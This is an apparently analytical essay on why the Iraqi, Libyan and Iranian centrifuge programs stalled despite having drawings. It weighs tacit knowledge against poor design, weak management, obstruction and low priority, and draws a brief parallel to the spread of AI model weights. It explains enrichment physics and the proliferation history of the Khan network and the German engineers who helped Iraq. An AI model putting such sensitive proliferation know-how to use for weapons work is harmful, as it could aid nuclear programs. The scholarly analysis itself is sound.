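# Tacit knowledge and manufacturing failure in the centrifuge programs of Iraq, Libya and Iran, and what they suggest about the spread of dangerous AI

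## How a gas centrifuge works and what tacit knowledge is

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. Plants full of these machines make most of the world's enriched uranium for power reactors, and the same plants can make the explosive material for a bomb. In the 1980s the governments of Iraq, Libya and Iran each set out in secret to build centrifuges. All three got drawings and parts from abroad, and some foreign engineers came to help.

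The three programs still took years, and Libya and Iraq never built a working plant. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and did not test a complete group of connected machines until April 2006. Libya began in the early 1980s and gave up its program in December 2003. Iraq started in the summer of 1987 and had just begun testing a modified European machine when the Gulf War ended its program in January 1991.

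One explanation is that drawings leave out the skill of the people who made the machines. Others are poor designs, bad management, obstruction from outside, and a government that did not care very much. The answer matters for AI as well, because anyone can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the papers and code behind them, as easily as a drawing. If a lack of practical know-how held back governments that had the drawings, it might also slow the spread of dangerous AI systems. But it might not, because running a file on a rented computer is very different from building a spinning metal tube.

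### Separating two nearly identical isotopes

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.72 percent is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the same element with a different mass) that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share to around 3.5 percent for reactor fuel and to 90 percent or more for weapons. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so a plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by only about one percent.

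Operators first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into the rotor, a thin-walled tube that spins about its own axis. The spin presses the gas against the wall while the random motion of the molecules spreads it back out. Heavier molecules crowd the wall slightly more than lighter ones do, which leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the standard formula for the size of the effect:

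separation factor = exp(ΔM·v² / 2RT)

The separation factor is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 near the axis, divided by the same ratio at the wall. ΔM is the difference in mass between the two kinds of gas, 0.003 kilograms per mole, v is the speed of the rotor wall, R is the universal gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, and a wall speed of 400 metres per second, the exponent is about 0.096 and the separation factor is about 1.10. At 200 metres per second, the separation factor is about 1.024.

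The small difference between those two numbers matters because enrichment compounds. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for every 138 of uranium-238, and weapons-grade uranium has nine for every one, so the ratio has to rise about 1,240-fold. That takes about 74 rounds if each one multiplies the ratio by 1.10, and nearly 300 if each one multiplies it by 1.024. The gain per round depends on the square of the rotor's speed, so a rotor at half the speed needs four times as many rounds.

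Real machines separate the isotopes more than the formula suggests, because their designers set up a slow circulation inside the rotor that carries the lighter isotope towards one end and the heavier towards the other. This in effect repeats the small separation along the length of the tube. Wood and colleagues put the separation factor of a typical machine at 1.2 to 1.5. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pushes the gas through porous barriers and has a factor of at most 1.004. Even with an early type of centrifuge, the gas needs to pass through only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons grade.

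A single centrifuge handles only milligrams of gas per second, so a plant runs many side by side in each stage and pipes the output of one stage into the next. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Iran's first complete cascade had 164 machines, and a sizeable plant has thousands.

Output per machine also rises with the length of the rotor and, steeply, with its speed (as the fourth power in theory, but closer to the square in practice). Designers therefore want long, fast rotors, though these are also the most likely to destroy themselves.

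### Where a program can fail

The first task is to make the rotor, a tube that must be very nearly straight and round. It must also be light for its strength, because the ratio of strength to density determines how fast it can spin before its wall tears apart.

Someone then has to balance the rotor. At these speeds, a speck on the rotor wall pulls outward with roughly a hundred thousand times its own weight. If nothing on the opposite side offsets it, the pull turns with the rotor and shakes both the rotor and whatever holds it. Carrigan (2007) writes in *Learning to build the bomb* that a single drop of sweat is more than enough to wreck a machine. Engineers may not learn much from the wreckage either. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization said that its failed centrifuges had "turned to powder".

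A balanced rotor must then keep spinning for months, and preferably years. Resonance makes this difficult. Any long tube has natural frequencies at which it bends most readily, and if the rotor turns at one of them, each turn bends it further until the machine breaks. A subcritical centrifuge stays below the lowest of these speeds, which in practice requires a short rotor. A supercritical centrifuge runs above that speed with a longer rotor, which does more separation but must pass through at least one dangerous speed every time it starts or stops. Its operators need a way to get it through without breaking it.

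The United States failed at this point during the Second World War, with more money and talent than any of the three later programs had. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, backed centrifuge work under Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia. In 1941 the centrifuge had nearly four times the funding of gaseous diffusion. Burr (2015), an analyst at the National Security Archive in Washington, records that the project's leaders stopped the work partly because the trial machines could not run for long without breaking down. The physicist R. Scott Kemp thinks the design was at fault, not a lack of skill. According to the summary of Kemp's history in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), the changes that later made the centrifuge reliable used engineering that was older than the Manhattan Project, but Beams never found them. A program with excellent workshops can therefore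 still fail if its design is wrong.

Uranium hexafluoride has to stay a gas inside the rotor, but it is most likely to condense at the wall, where the pressure is highest. If some does, the deposit unbalances the rotor, so a machine that spins well when empty may crash once it is filled with the gas.

The last step is to connect the machines in a cascade, where small failure rates compound. If each machine has a one percent chance of failing in a given month, the chance that all 164 machines in a cascade like Iran's get through the month is about 19 percent. The operators must also keep gas flowing steadily through every stage as machines fail. In February 1960 Union Carbide, the company that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory for the US Atomic Energy Commission, found no sign that anyone had yet run even two centrifuges connected together.

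### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, copy and send, such as drawings, papers and computer code. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people gain by practice and have not put, or cannot put, fully into words. These definitions are close to the ones Carrigan takes from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who applied the idea to the design of nuclear weapons.

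The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, and he summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell". It began as part of a political argument. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, explains that Polanyi feared state planning of science. Polanyi argued that research depends on knowledge too personal for the state to possess, so only working scientists are fit to manage research.

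Early cyclotrons, the first circular particle accelerators, are a common example of tacit knowledge. Ernest Lawrence's group developed them at Berkeley in the 1930s and published many papers about them. Even so, Dennis writes, builders elsewhere often got stuck unless they had one of Lawrence's students on hand, and Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the decade, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. According to Berkeley Lab's own history, *The Headmaster and His School*, almost every cyclotron laboratory in 1939 had direct ties to Berkeley. Japanese visitors went home and copied everything they had seen there, including makeshift repairs, which was sensible if they couldn't tell which details mattered.

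Ties to Berkeley alone do not prove much, since anybody building a cyclotron would hire from there if they could. Frédéric Joliot's attempt in Paris is better evidence, because he tried to build one without Berkeley's people. He got the magnet design wrong and had to ask Berkeley for help. But that error seems at least as likely to have come from a mistake in the calculations or drawings as from a lack of hands-on skill.

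The sociologist Harry Collins studied this effect more directly. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later visited the five North American laboratories where the technique had come from. Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a place that already had one, or had hired somebody who had worked there. Another British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when it did not work and they could not see why.

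The experts did not fully understand the laser either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to follow this advice found it impossible. Yet two other laboratories had lasers that worked perfectly well with cruder electrodes. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

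Some of what Collins found was deliberate secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that its articles contained enough to prove it had built the laser but never enough to let anyone else build one. Collins also conceded that a laboratory might one day succeed from publications alone, or reinvent the laser without them. The study was small, covering twelve laboratories and one device, but it shows quite well that instructions can look complete and still lack something that neither the writer nor the reader has noticed.

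A later paper separates these cases. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, distinguishes five sorts of knowledge that pass between people who work side by side:

- tricks that the expert hides, or that a journal has no room for
- details that the expert never thinks to mention and the learner never thinks to ask about
- things that an expert can show but not describe
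- habits that matter although nobody has realized it
- abilities, like speaking one's native language, that people have without knowing how they do it

The paper describes a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals that Western laboratories failed to match for about twenty years. A group in Glasgow matched it in 1999, after a week in Moscow and repeated visits from a Russian colleague. The group's leader said they had mainly learned patience.

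How long a shortage of know-how lasts depends on the kind of knowledge that is missing. A trade secret lasts until someone reveals it. An important habit that nobody has noticed spreads only through the person who has it, at least until research explains it. Sometimes a manufacturer builds the skill into a machine, which ends the shortage. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy the equipment and learn to operate it.

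### Where the designs came from

The centrifuges that Iraq, Libya and Iran tried to build all descend from the work of German and Austrian scientists whom the Soviet Union captured and put to work on enrichment after the war. Two of them, Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, solved the mechanical problems that had defeated Beams. Zippe was freed in 1956 and by 1958 was at the University of Virginia, repeating the Soviet work on an unclassified project whose reports anyone could read. Carrigan notes that one of those reports later helped Iraq. The United States persuaded its allies to make the technology secret only in 1960. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop it together, and the following year their industrial partners founded Urenco to sell enrichment. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a contractor of Urenco's Dutch partner in the early 1970s and,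 according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, had obtained designs for several of its centrifuges before he left for Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan's first two types, the P-1 and P-2, were based on the stolen designs, and Khan's smuggling network later sold both designs and parts to Iran and Libya. Iraq suspected that Khan's offer was a trap, turned it down and relied on German engineers instead.

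Zippe brought the Soviet work to Virginia in person, and Khan spent time among the Dutch engineers before copying their designs. Iran and Libya got some training from their suppliers, but much of what they received was documents and parts.

In 1960, well before Khan's thefts, a Union Carbide study estimated how long different countries would need to produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges. Burr reports its estimates as about five years for an industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for a country like Brazil, and eight for a country like Egypt, provided that an industrial country helped. These were educated guesses, since nobody had yet built such a plant. Iran took about nineteen years from its first blueprints to its first complete cascade, which produced minute quantities of low-enriched uranium in 2006.

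## Five explanations for slow centrifuge programs

Iran took nineteen years, more than twice as long as the Union Carbide study had allowed for a country like Egypt. The best-known theory of why a country can have the drawings and still take so long comes from two Edinburgh sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They studied the design of the bomb, not centrifuges, but their argument about skill could apply to both. Their 1995 article is reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996).

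### Whether nuclear weapons could be "uninvented"

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the bomb could be uninvented if building one takes tacit knowledge, which dies with the people who have it unless they train successors. People often say the bomb can't be uninvented because the physics is in the textbooks, but this assumes that textbook knowledge is enough to build one.

Some of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first bombs. By the spring of 1943 its physicists understood most of the nuclear physics they needed. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the rest would be easy once somebody had produced the explosive material. An early plan provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some purified plutonium, but many did engineering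 work that the physicists had expected to be simple.

This shows that the physicists badly underestimated the job. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because they may have lacked explicit knowledge of metallurgy and engineering instead. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this. They think the record points to tacit knowledge, but they admit that historians of the project had not been looking into the question.

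They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers were using computer programs of up to a million lines, but they told the interviewers that the programs only approximated an explosion and that knowing when to trust them took judgment. One designer had tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook and failed. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to master the work. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States at the time ranged from fifty to seventy.

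The designers had a motive for saying that judgment mattered. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and a ban would be easier to defend if the computer programs were good enough on their own. But the minority who favored a ban also thought that judgment mattered, and so did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. The three-year pause in US testing that began in 1958 also provides some evidence. As senior people left, the remaining staff came to trust the calculations more. When testing resumed, they found that they had severely underestimated how aging affected the weapons. The calculations were clearly less complete than their users believed, although the people who had left might have missed the problem too.

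A bigger difficulty is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons, in which small errors can ruin the result. Simpler weapons tolerate larger errors, so a country that wanted only a basic one might need much less judgment.

MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked at how long other countries took. The United States needed about three years from the start of its program to its first test. The Soviet Union needed four, Britain and France five each, and China about nine. The later programs all knew that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet and British teams set out to copy an American one, but none was faster than the American program. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain still needed far more staff than it had planned for. In 1944, planners expected a British atomic research establishment to employ fewer than 400 people. By 1952, it had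 grown into a program with more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon.

Some of the record counts against the theory. The first test in each of these later countries seems to have worked, which is surprising if the skill is hard to acquire at a distance. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had. The total times also combine designing a weapon with producing the material for it, so nobody knows how long the design would have taken alone. Centrifuges are used to produce that material, but none of these five countries used them for its first bomb, so the totals don't directly show how long centrifuge work takes either.

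The claim about uninvention was a conditional one. If all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, people who wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old documents in front of them. MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to overstate this:

- Everyone would still know that the bomb had worked, so early failures would not persuade them to give up.
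- Engineers could bring relevant skills from nuclear power and from other military work.
- A country that wanted only a crude weapon might find an easier route than any program had taken so far.

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi add that South Africa had to some extent taken such short cuts. They ended up comparing the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and may give others time to notice. Later, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. On this view, disarmament would have to undo the whole network, and the erosion of tacit knowledge is only one part of that.

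### Slower, but not stopped

Dennis makes the more modest claim that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The program fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer. A government with enough time and money, a civilian nuclear industry and the determination to continue will probably succeed anyway.

One of Dennis's examples is the Soviet copy of the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, handed over a detailed diagram and description in 1945. Nobody from the American project joined the Soviet one, so the case is close to a test of how much documents help without experienced people. The Soviet team took four years to copy the bomb. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 staff, officials asked why so many were needed, but the work eventually took many times that number. Khariton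 later recalled that the team had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

But the Soviet Union also had to build a whole nuclear industry in those four years, in a country that the war had wrecked. Even a highly skilled team would want to check stolen papers, so repeating the experiments does not in itself show that the team lacked tacit knowledge.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, looks like a cleaner case. It opened in 1952, and staff with the right clearance could read whatever Los Alamos had written down. It also did not have to produce its own nuclear material. Yet its first two tests failed in 1953, one so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. A third test in 1954 gave less than a tenth of the expected yield, and Livermore had no success until March 1955.

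Livermore had also decided not to copy Los Alamos. As Dennis acknowledges, its designers were trying out new materials and techniques, and an experienced team might have failed with the same ideas. Bad design therefore explains the failures about as well as lack of skill does.

Dennis also points out that a lot of the necessary skill isn't specific to bombs. Nearly every technically minded man in America between the wars had built radios as a hobby, so the physicists of the Manhattan Project could already solder, read a circuit diagram and trace a fault. A country without such hobbyists, or without good machine shops, starts at a disadvantage, and it may be short of ordinary tradesmen rather than people who know nuclear secrets.

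Dennis's version is more plausible than a claim that documents are useless, but harder to refute, because delays of six months and fifteen years would both count as slowing a program. To be useful, the claim needs an estimate of how much of a delay came from missing skill, which requires comparing missing skill with the other possible causes.

### What each explanation would lead one to expect

Besides missing tacit knowledge, four main explanations could account for a slow centrifuge program: poor designs or defective parts, weak state capacity and management, obstruction from outside, and low priority. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* describes most of these as barriers that can each stop a country from using technology it has obtained. The explanations should leave somewhat different evidence.

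If missing tacit knowledge is the main cause, progress should jump when experienced people arrive, even if the drawings, parts and budget stay the same. It should stall again if they leave before they have taught anyone, and more documents should make little difference. Progress should also jump when a country's own scientists return from training abroad. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists abroad and brought them home, as South Africa did with five laboratory heads who trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. This explanation would be less likely if the machines kept breaking after the experts came, or if a team succeeded from documents alone. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, sees evidence that even developing countries may already have enough technical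 ability for a basic centrifuge.

If poor designs or defective parts slowed a program, experts should fail with them too, and the supplier should have had similar trouble with the same machine. A better design should help quickly, even with the same staff. Jesse Beams's wartime centrifuges may be an example, if Kemp is right that the design was at fault. The Khan network's goods are also suspect. According to Montgomery, Khan had stolen plans for a machine that Urenco had already abandoned, the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and some of the parts supplied with them were used or broken.

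The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer attributes the failures of Iraq and Libya to weak state capacity. Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, makes a related argument about management in general. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) counts seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. Hymans argues that the later projects did worse because most were in developing countries whose leaders bullied their scientists and politicized technical decisions. Money does not seem to explain the difference, since China built a bomb while very poor, and Iraq and Libya spent oil wealth on their projects without success.

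In *A theory of nuclear weapons project efficiency and inefficiency*, Hymans (2012) expects projects to run well or badly depending on how motivated their scientists and technicians are. If poor motivation is the main cause of delay, there should be trouble throughout the program, including in jobs that need no rare skill, such as ordering and installing equipment. Progress should also change when the managers change, even if the engineers stay. China may be an example, because its program fared poorly when Mao was bullying the Communist Party and better when the party restrained him.

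The averages alone cannot establish this, because the later one is based on three countries and much besides the quality of management changed after 1970. The obvious alternative explanation is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hymans replies that its controls became formidable only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began. This is a good answer about the treaty, but it doesn't rule out every other change.

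If outside obstruction explains a program's slow progress, work should stop or slow after a seized shipment, a bombing or an act of sabotage, and pick up again once the program has replaced what it lost. Engineers should do well where they already have what they need. Obstruction cannot be the main reason for years of failure before anybody interfered with a program, but it can still make other problems worse. Montgomery notes that export controls and sabotage do more harm to a country that struggles to make its own parts.

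A program that is slow because it has low priority should look neglected, with a small budget, few staff, long gaps in which little happens, and equipment that nobody is in a hurry to use. It should also speed up when a leader adds people and money, without any new technical help. Hymans argues that other analysts have cause and effect backwards, and that leaders lose interest because their programs are going badly. France built its bomb with only lukewarm support from its leaders. So it matters whether the neglect came before or after the technical failures, though Montgomery warns that a lack of motivation is inherently difficult to study.

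### Why one country's history rarely settles the question

These tests are hard to apply when several things change at once. A foreign expert may bring better drawings, parts and the address of a supplier. If the program then improves, the expert's skill may have had little to do with it. A government that starts to care more about a project may also replace its managers and raise its budget at the same time.

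The causes also produce one another. Export controls can keep out experts as well as parts. Good engineers leave a badly run laboratory and take their skill with them. Staff who receive only defective parts can't practice on sound ones. A saboteur may supply the defects, and the engineers might then blame themselves. Dennis suggests that somebody could have sabotaged the equipment Libya was buying in this way.

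For the same reason, there may be no single answer to what share of a delay each cause produced. The share can depend on the order of the work, even when the parts and the people are the same. Suppose a program needs six years to train its workshop staff and five years to obtain sound parts. If it can do both at once, it takes six years, and having sound parts from the first day would have saved no time. If the staff cannot start training until they have sound parts, it takes eleven years, and having those parts from the first day would have saved five.

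Tacit knowledge is also too easy to invoke after a program fails. If the program had the drawings, an analyst can infer that it lacked something the drawings did not contain, and call that tacit knowledge. This only names whatever was missing, and it would fit any failure equally well. To explain the failure, the analyst has to say which skill was missing and at which step, and then show that people who had the skill succeeded with the same materials where others failed.

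One also has to check that what was missing was a skill. Khan's plans did not explain why the designers had preferred some materials to others, and Montgomery counts this as missing tacit knowledge. But the designers could presumably have written down most of their reasons, in which case the problem belongs with the incomplete plans. Weak management also explains little if the only evidence of it is that the program failed. Hymans admits that the quality of a state's institutions is difficult to measure precisely.

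Scholars disagree sharply about why Iraq failed to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat its program as a test of whether a country can use money to make up for a lack of skill. Iraq had money, computing power, a fairly large technical workforce, and a great deal of advanced equipment from Western companies, but by 1991 it still had no bomb. They attribute this largely to a lack of skilled people. Hymans blames years of bullying, and thinks a well-motivated professional team could probably have built a bomb at the same well-equipped sites within a couple of years.

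They also disagree about Israel's 1981 air raid, which destroyed Iraq's unfinished Osiraq reactor. MacKenzie and Spinardi see the raid as a setback, because Iraq lost its likely source of plutonium and had to turn to uranium enrichment, which is harder. Hymans thinks it helped the program by turning Saddam Hussein's vague intentions into a firm commitment. Both could be right, since the raid may have made Iraq more determined and its task harder.

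## Case evidence from Iraq, 1987 to 1991

MacKenzie, Spinardi and Hymans were writing about Iraq's whole effort to build a bomb. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who uncovered it, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The centrifuge program was a small part of this effort, started late and lasted less than three and a half years. Union Carbide had allowed five years even for a country like Sweden, so Iraq is a poor example of a long delay. It is more useful as a test of what experts add, because the team worked for a year without them and then for about two years with them.

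### An old design and poor workshops

After Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in June 1981, Iraqi scientists compared the ways of enriching uranium and decided that centrifuges were too difficult. David Albright, an American analyst who took part in the inspections and later interviewed many of the people involved, gives their reasons in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). Centrifuges needed special materials and parts that moved very fast. The Iraqis preferred electromagnetic separation, which sorts the isotopes with large magnets, partly because its stationary equipment suited engineers with little experience. Gaseous diffusion was their second choice. Iraq therefore spent nearly six years on other methods before trying centrifuges, which was longer than it ever spent on centrifuges.

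In August 1987, Iraq's gaseous diffusion group moved to a new site at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, and began to work on centrifuges under Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. The change followed a quarrel between the group's leader, Mahdi Obeidi, and Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the head of the enrichment program. Obeidi had worked in the nuclear program since 1979, according to a review of the memoir *The Bomb In My Garden* on the blog Musings on Iraq (2026). Inspectors mostly thought that the two men had fallen out and that the group had lost faith in Jaffar's magnets. Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the program, told Albright that Obeidi had boasted to Kamel that the group could separate uranium in the laboratory, failed to do it, and blamed Jaffar.

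Iraq's centrifuge program started with Jesse Beams's old American design, and much of the mechanical information was in the open literature. The team built its first machine quickly, by the end of 1987, but then spent two years trying to make it run properly. The machine vibrated too much, leaked and used too much power.

Some of this was the fault of the workshops, which Albright says had poor machine tools, inexperienced staff and a shortage of tooling. Obeidi's people supervised the work in the factories and checked the parts, but they still had to reject a large share of them. They also knew little about the theory of fast rotating machines and had poor instruments, so for a long time they couldn't tell why the machine would not reach its intended speed. After importing better test equipment, they found that the cause was badly machined parts, which an experienced engineer might have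 guessed without it.

Beams's design was also weak. Once it contained gas, the machine turned too slowly to separate uranium noticeably, and the team never put uranium gas into it. Either the design or the Iraqi machinists' lack of skill would have caused trouble on its own, so we can't tell from the first year which problem mattered more.

The Iraqis knew the design was inferior and used it partly for practice. One of them later said that without this experience, the team might not have understood the drawings of the European centrifuge when they arrived. Senior colleagues thought the new designs "might have looked strange".

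### The engineers who came in 1988

Early in 1988 the group asked for help from a German firm that was already working for Iraq's missile program. The fullest account of what followed is *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology, Part I*, one of the Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks that the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) published in 2003. Albright founded ISIS, a Washington research group, so the case studies are not independent of his own work.

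Iraq was lucky that Walter Busse, a retired engineer, happened to telephone the German firm about a different customer. Busse had once run centrifuge manufacturing at a German contractor of Urenco. The firm hired him and took him to Baghdad that spring. He recommended a former colleague, Bruno Stemmler, a physical chemist who had directed the contractor's first separation laboratory and felt underpaid.

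In August 1988 Busse and Stemmler flew to Baghdad. Stemmler carried a stack of documents 20 to 30 centimeters thick, including classified assembly drawings of two European centrifuges, one subcritical and one supercritical. The designs dated from the late 1960s and early 1970s but were far better than Beams's. Stemmler later supplied about 70 classified reports and some parts. Karl Heinz Schaab, a third German, joined them in the spring of 1989 and brought about 90 more reports. He had developed and assembled rotors as a laboratory technician at the same contractor.

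*Nuclear*, the 2004 report by the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, describes progress before August 1988 as slow. The Iraqis copied the European design data immediately. By February 1989 they had drawn up four subcritical versions of their own, and they kept running the old machine for training until late that year.

### What the drawings gave and what the people gave

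When the Iraqis later assessed Stemmler's help, they rated the drawings and documents highest. Albright notes that these did not specify every part, and that the Iraqis worked out the remaining details without foreign help. This is some evidence that a design can be useful without its designers, although by then the team had practiced on the old machine.

The Iraqis also valued talking to Stemmler. He had forgotten a lot, but they said that even his wrong or incomplete answers helped them analyze the problems they were working on. Presumably they could still learn from a wrong answer what an experienced person would worry about.

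Some of the help was practical. When Stemmler first visited Rashdiya, he could hear a vacuum problem in the old machine's test stand as he walked towards it. He fixed it fairly easily, but the problem had been holding up the work. Busse spent two days getting a large drill to run at an arms factory. Schaab was even more useful in this way. Obeidi described him as "very good with his hands", according to *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology, Part II*. Schaab built test equipment, assembled rotors, and impressed senior Iraqis with how easily he could balance one.

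Stemmler made the clearest claim about tacit knowledge. He had helped invent one of the steps in preparing the rotors, and he gave the Iraqis what he considered enough written information to start doing it. But he said that it "takes a long time to develop a feeling for the process", and he expected to spend many months in Iraq experimenting alongside them. Polanyi would have predicted this. However, Stemmler was also negotiating for a professorship in Baghdad that would come with a house on the Tigris, a butler and a chauffeur, so he had good reason to seem hard to replace.

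Much of what the Germans contributed could have been written down. Busse told the Iraqis which manufacturers made the best machine tools. In September 1989 Obeidi, Schaab and a co-owner of the German firm signed four handwritten pages that listed, among other things, the test equipment the prototype would need. ISIS later showed the list to a scientist who had worked at the same contractor as the three engineers. He or she thought the Iraqis could not have drawn up the list by themselves, but could have copied the equipment fairly easily after working with it. So this knowledge was explicit, but Iraq had lacked someone who knew what to put on the list. In Collins's account, a learner never thinks to ask about this kind of detail.

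Schaab thought that Iraq's real shortage was of people who could turn a design into a series of machining steps. The senior people had studied in Europe and the United States and knew what they wanted, and there were people to operate the machines. *Does Iraq have the bomb?*, an article in the Australian newspaper Green Left, quotes Stemmler as saying, similarly, that Iraq had between 5 and 15 good centrifuge designers but few technical support staff. The two men were close friends, so their opinions may not be fully independent. If they were right, the skill Iraq lacked was of a fairly ordinary industrial kind, like that of Dennis's radio hobbyists, though Iraq still had more of it than Libya.

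The team sent 22 of its people to a piping and welding course in Germany in late 1989, according to *Education and Training*, another of the Case Studies. About half were engineers, and most of the rest were welders or materials specialists. The company that ran the course became suspicious and canceled a second one planned for early 1990.

Schaab also noticed that the Iraqis often ordered parts that were much more precise than necessary, which made some nearly impossible to manufacture. Like some of the laser builders Collins studied, they may not have known which details mattered. Schaab thought they were also afraid of their superiors. Frightened people ask for more precision than they need so that nobody can blame them for asking for too little. At the September 1989 meetings, Schaab told Obeidi that he could not deliver everything on the proposed schedule. Obeidi, who was shaking, begged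 Schaab to sign it anyway and said that otherwise his superiors would "cut off my head".

Hymans is right that these scientists worked under threat, and the threats probably did some harm. Schaab signed a schedule he did not expect to meet, and missed it. But the team had a modern centrifuge spinning within two years of getting the drawings, so bullying is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, at least to building a prototype.

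In 1999 a German court tried Schaab for treason over the sale of drawings of a more advanced, supercritical centrifuge. It sentenced him to five years, but he went free because the time he had already spent in a Brazilian jail counted threefold. According to *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology, Part III*, the court found that the documents had considerable technical value to Iraq, but did not by themselves contain enough knowledge to develop and manufacture a centrifuge. The finding is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it sounds, because the set of drawings was incomplete and Iraq never built that machine. The missing knowledge may have been in the missing drawings.

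### Trouble making the parts

After its experience with the old machine, the team did not expect to make good parts in Iraq, so in late 1988 it decided to buy most of the parts for 50 prototypes from Europe. Export controls kept it from getting some of them, but it got enough to continue its research.

The rotors were the worst problem. The German firm agreed to supply about 50 metal rotors. It built machines for forming precision tubes and had Busse on its payroll, but it could not make rotors that met the specification. By July 1989 the Iraqis were complaining about this, according to the minutes of their meetings.

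This failure happened in Germany, so neither Iraqi workshops nor Iraqi management can explain it. Making such rotors took practice. At Busse's old company, the first tube that met the specification had been so hard to produce that it became a prized object. But the firm's equipment may also have been inadequate. One of its owners had watched Brazilian engineers struggle to make rotors on one of the firm's machines, and later concluded that its machines were not precise enough. The equipment seems the more likely cause because Busse had made rotors elsewhere, although the Iraqis found that some of his knowledge was out of date.

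Schaab solved the immediate problem by making rotors himself, from a different material, at his own small company. He supplied 38 of them in early 1990. The Iraqis tested the first batch, found it unsatisfactory and calculated a stronger design. Schaab did his own calculations and agreed that theirs was better. The Iraqis could evidently do the theory and the testing, but they had not mastered making either kind of rotor when the program ended.

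In late 1988, before the Iraqi team had a working prototype of the new design, its leaders argued over whether to buy production machinery straight away. Much of the equipment would be useless if the design changed, but if the team waited, Western governments might find out and stop the sales. They decided to order a whole factory. It was to be south of Baghdad and was supposed to make 1,000 centrifuges a year at first and 4,000 later. The planners set the targets this high because they expected to throw many of the centrifuges away.

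That approach used money in place of skill. If three out of four machines are bad, a factory that makes 4,000 a year still produces 1,000 good ones, as long as it has enough material and somebody can identify the good ones. Nobody knows whether the approach would have worked. The two main buildings fell behind schedule, partly because the Iraqis had to tell foreign contractors what they wanted without revealing what the buildings were for, and partly because they kept changing the plans as they learned more.

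### When the first machine ran

The sources agree that Iraq had a modern centrifuge running by the end of 1990, but they differ about when it first worked. Albright writes that most of the parts had arrived by March 1990 and that a mechanical test stand, which spins the machine without uranium, was operating about a month later with one of Schaab's rotors. After a few more months the machine reached high speed. In July the team started a second stand, which used uranium gas.

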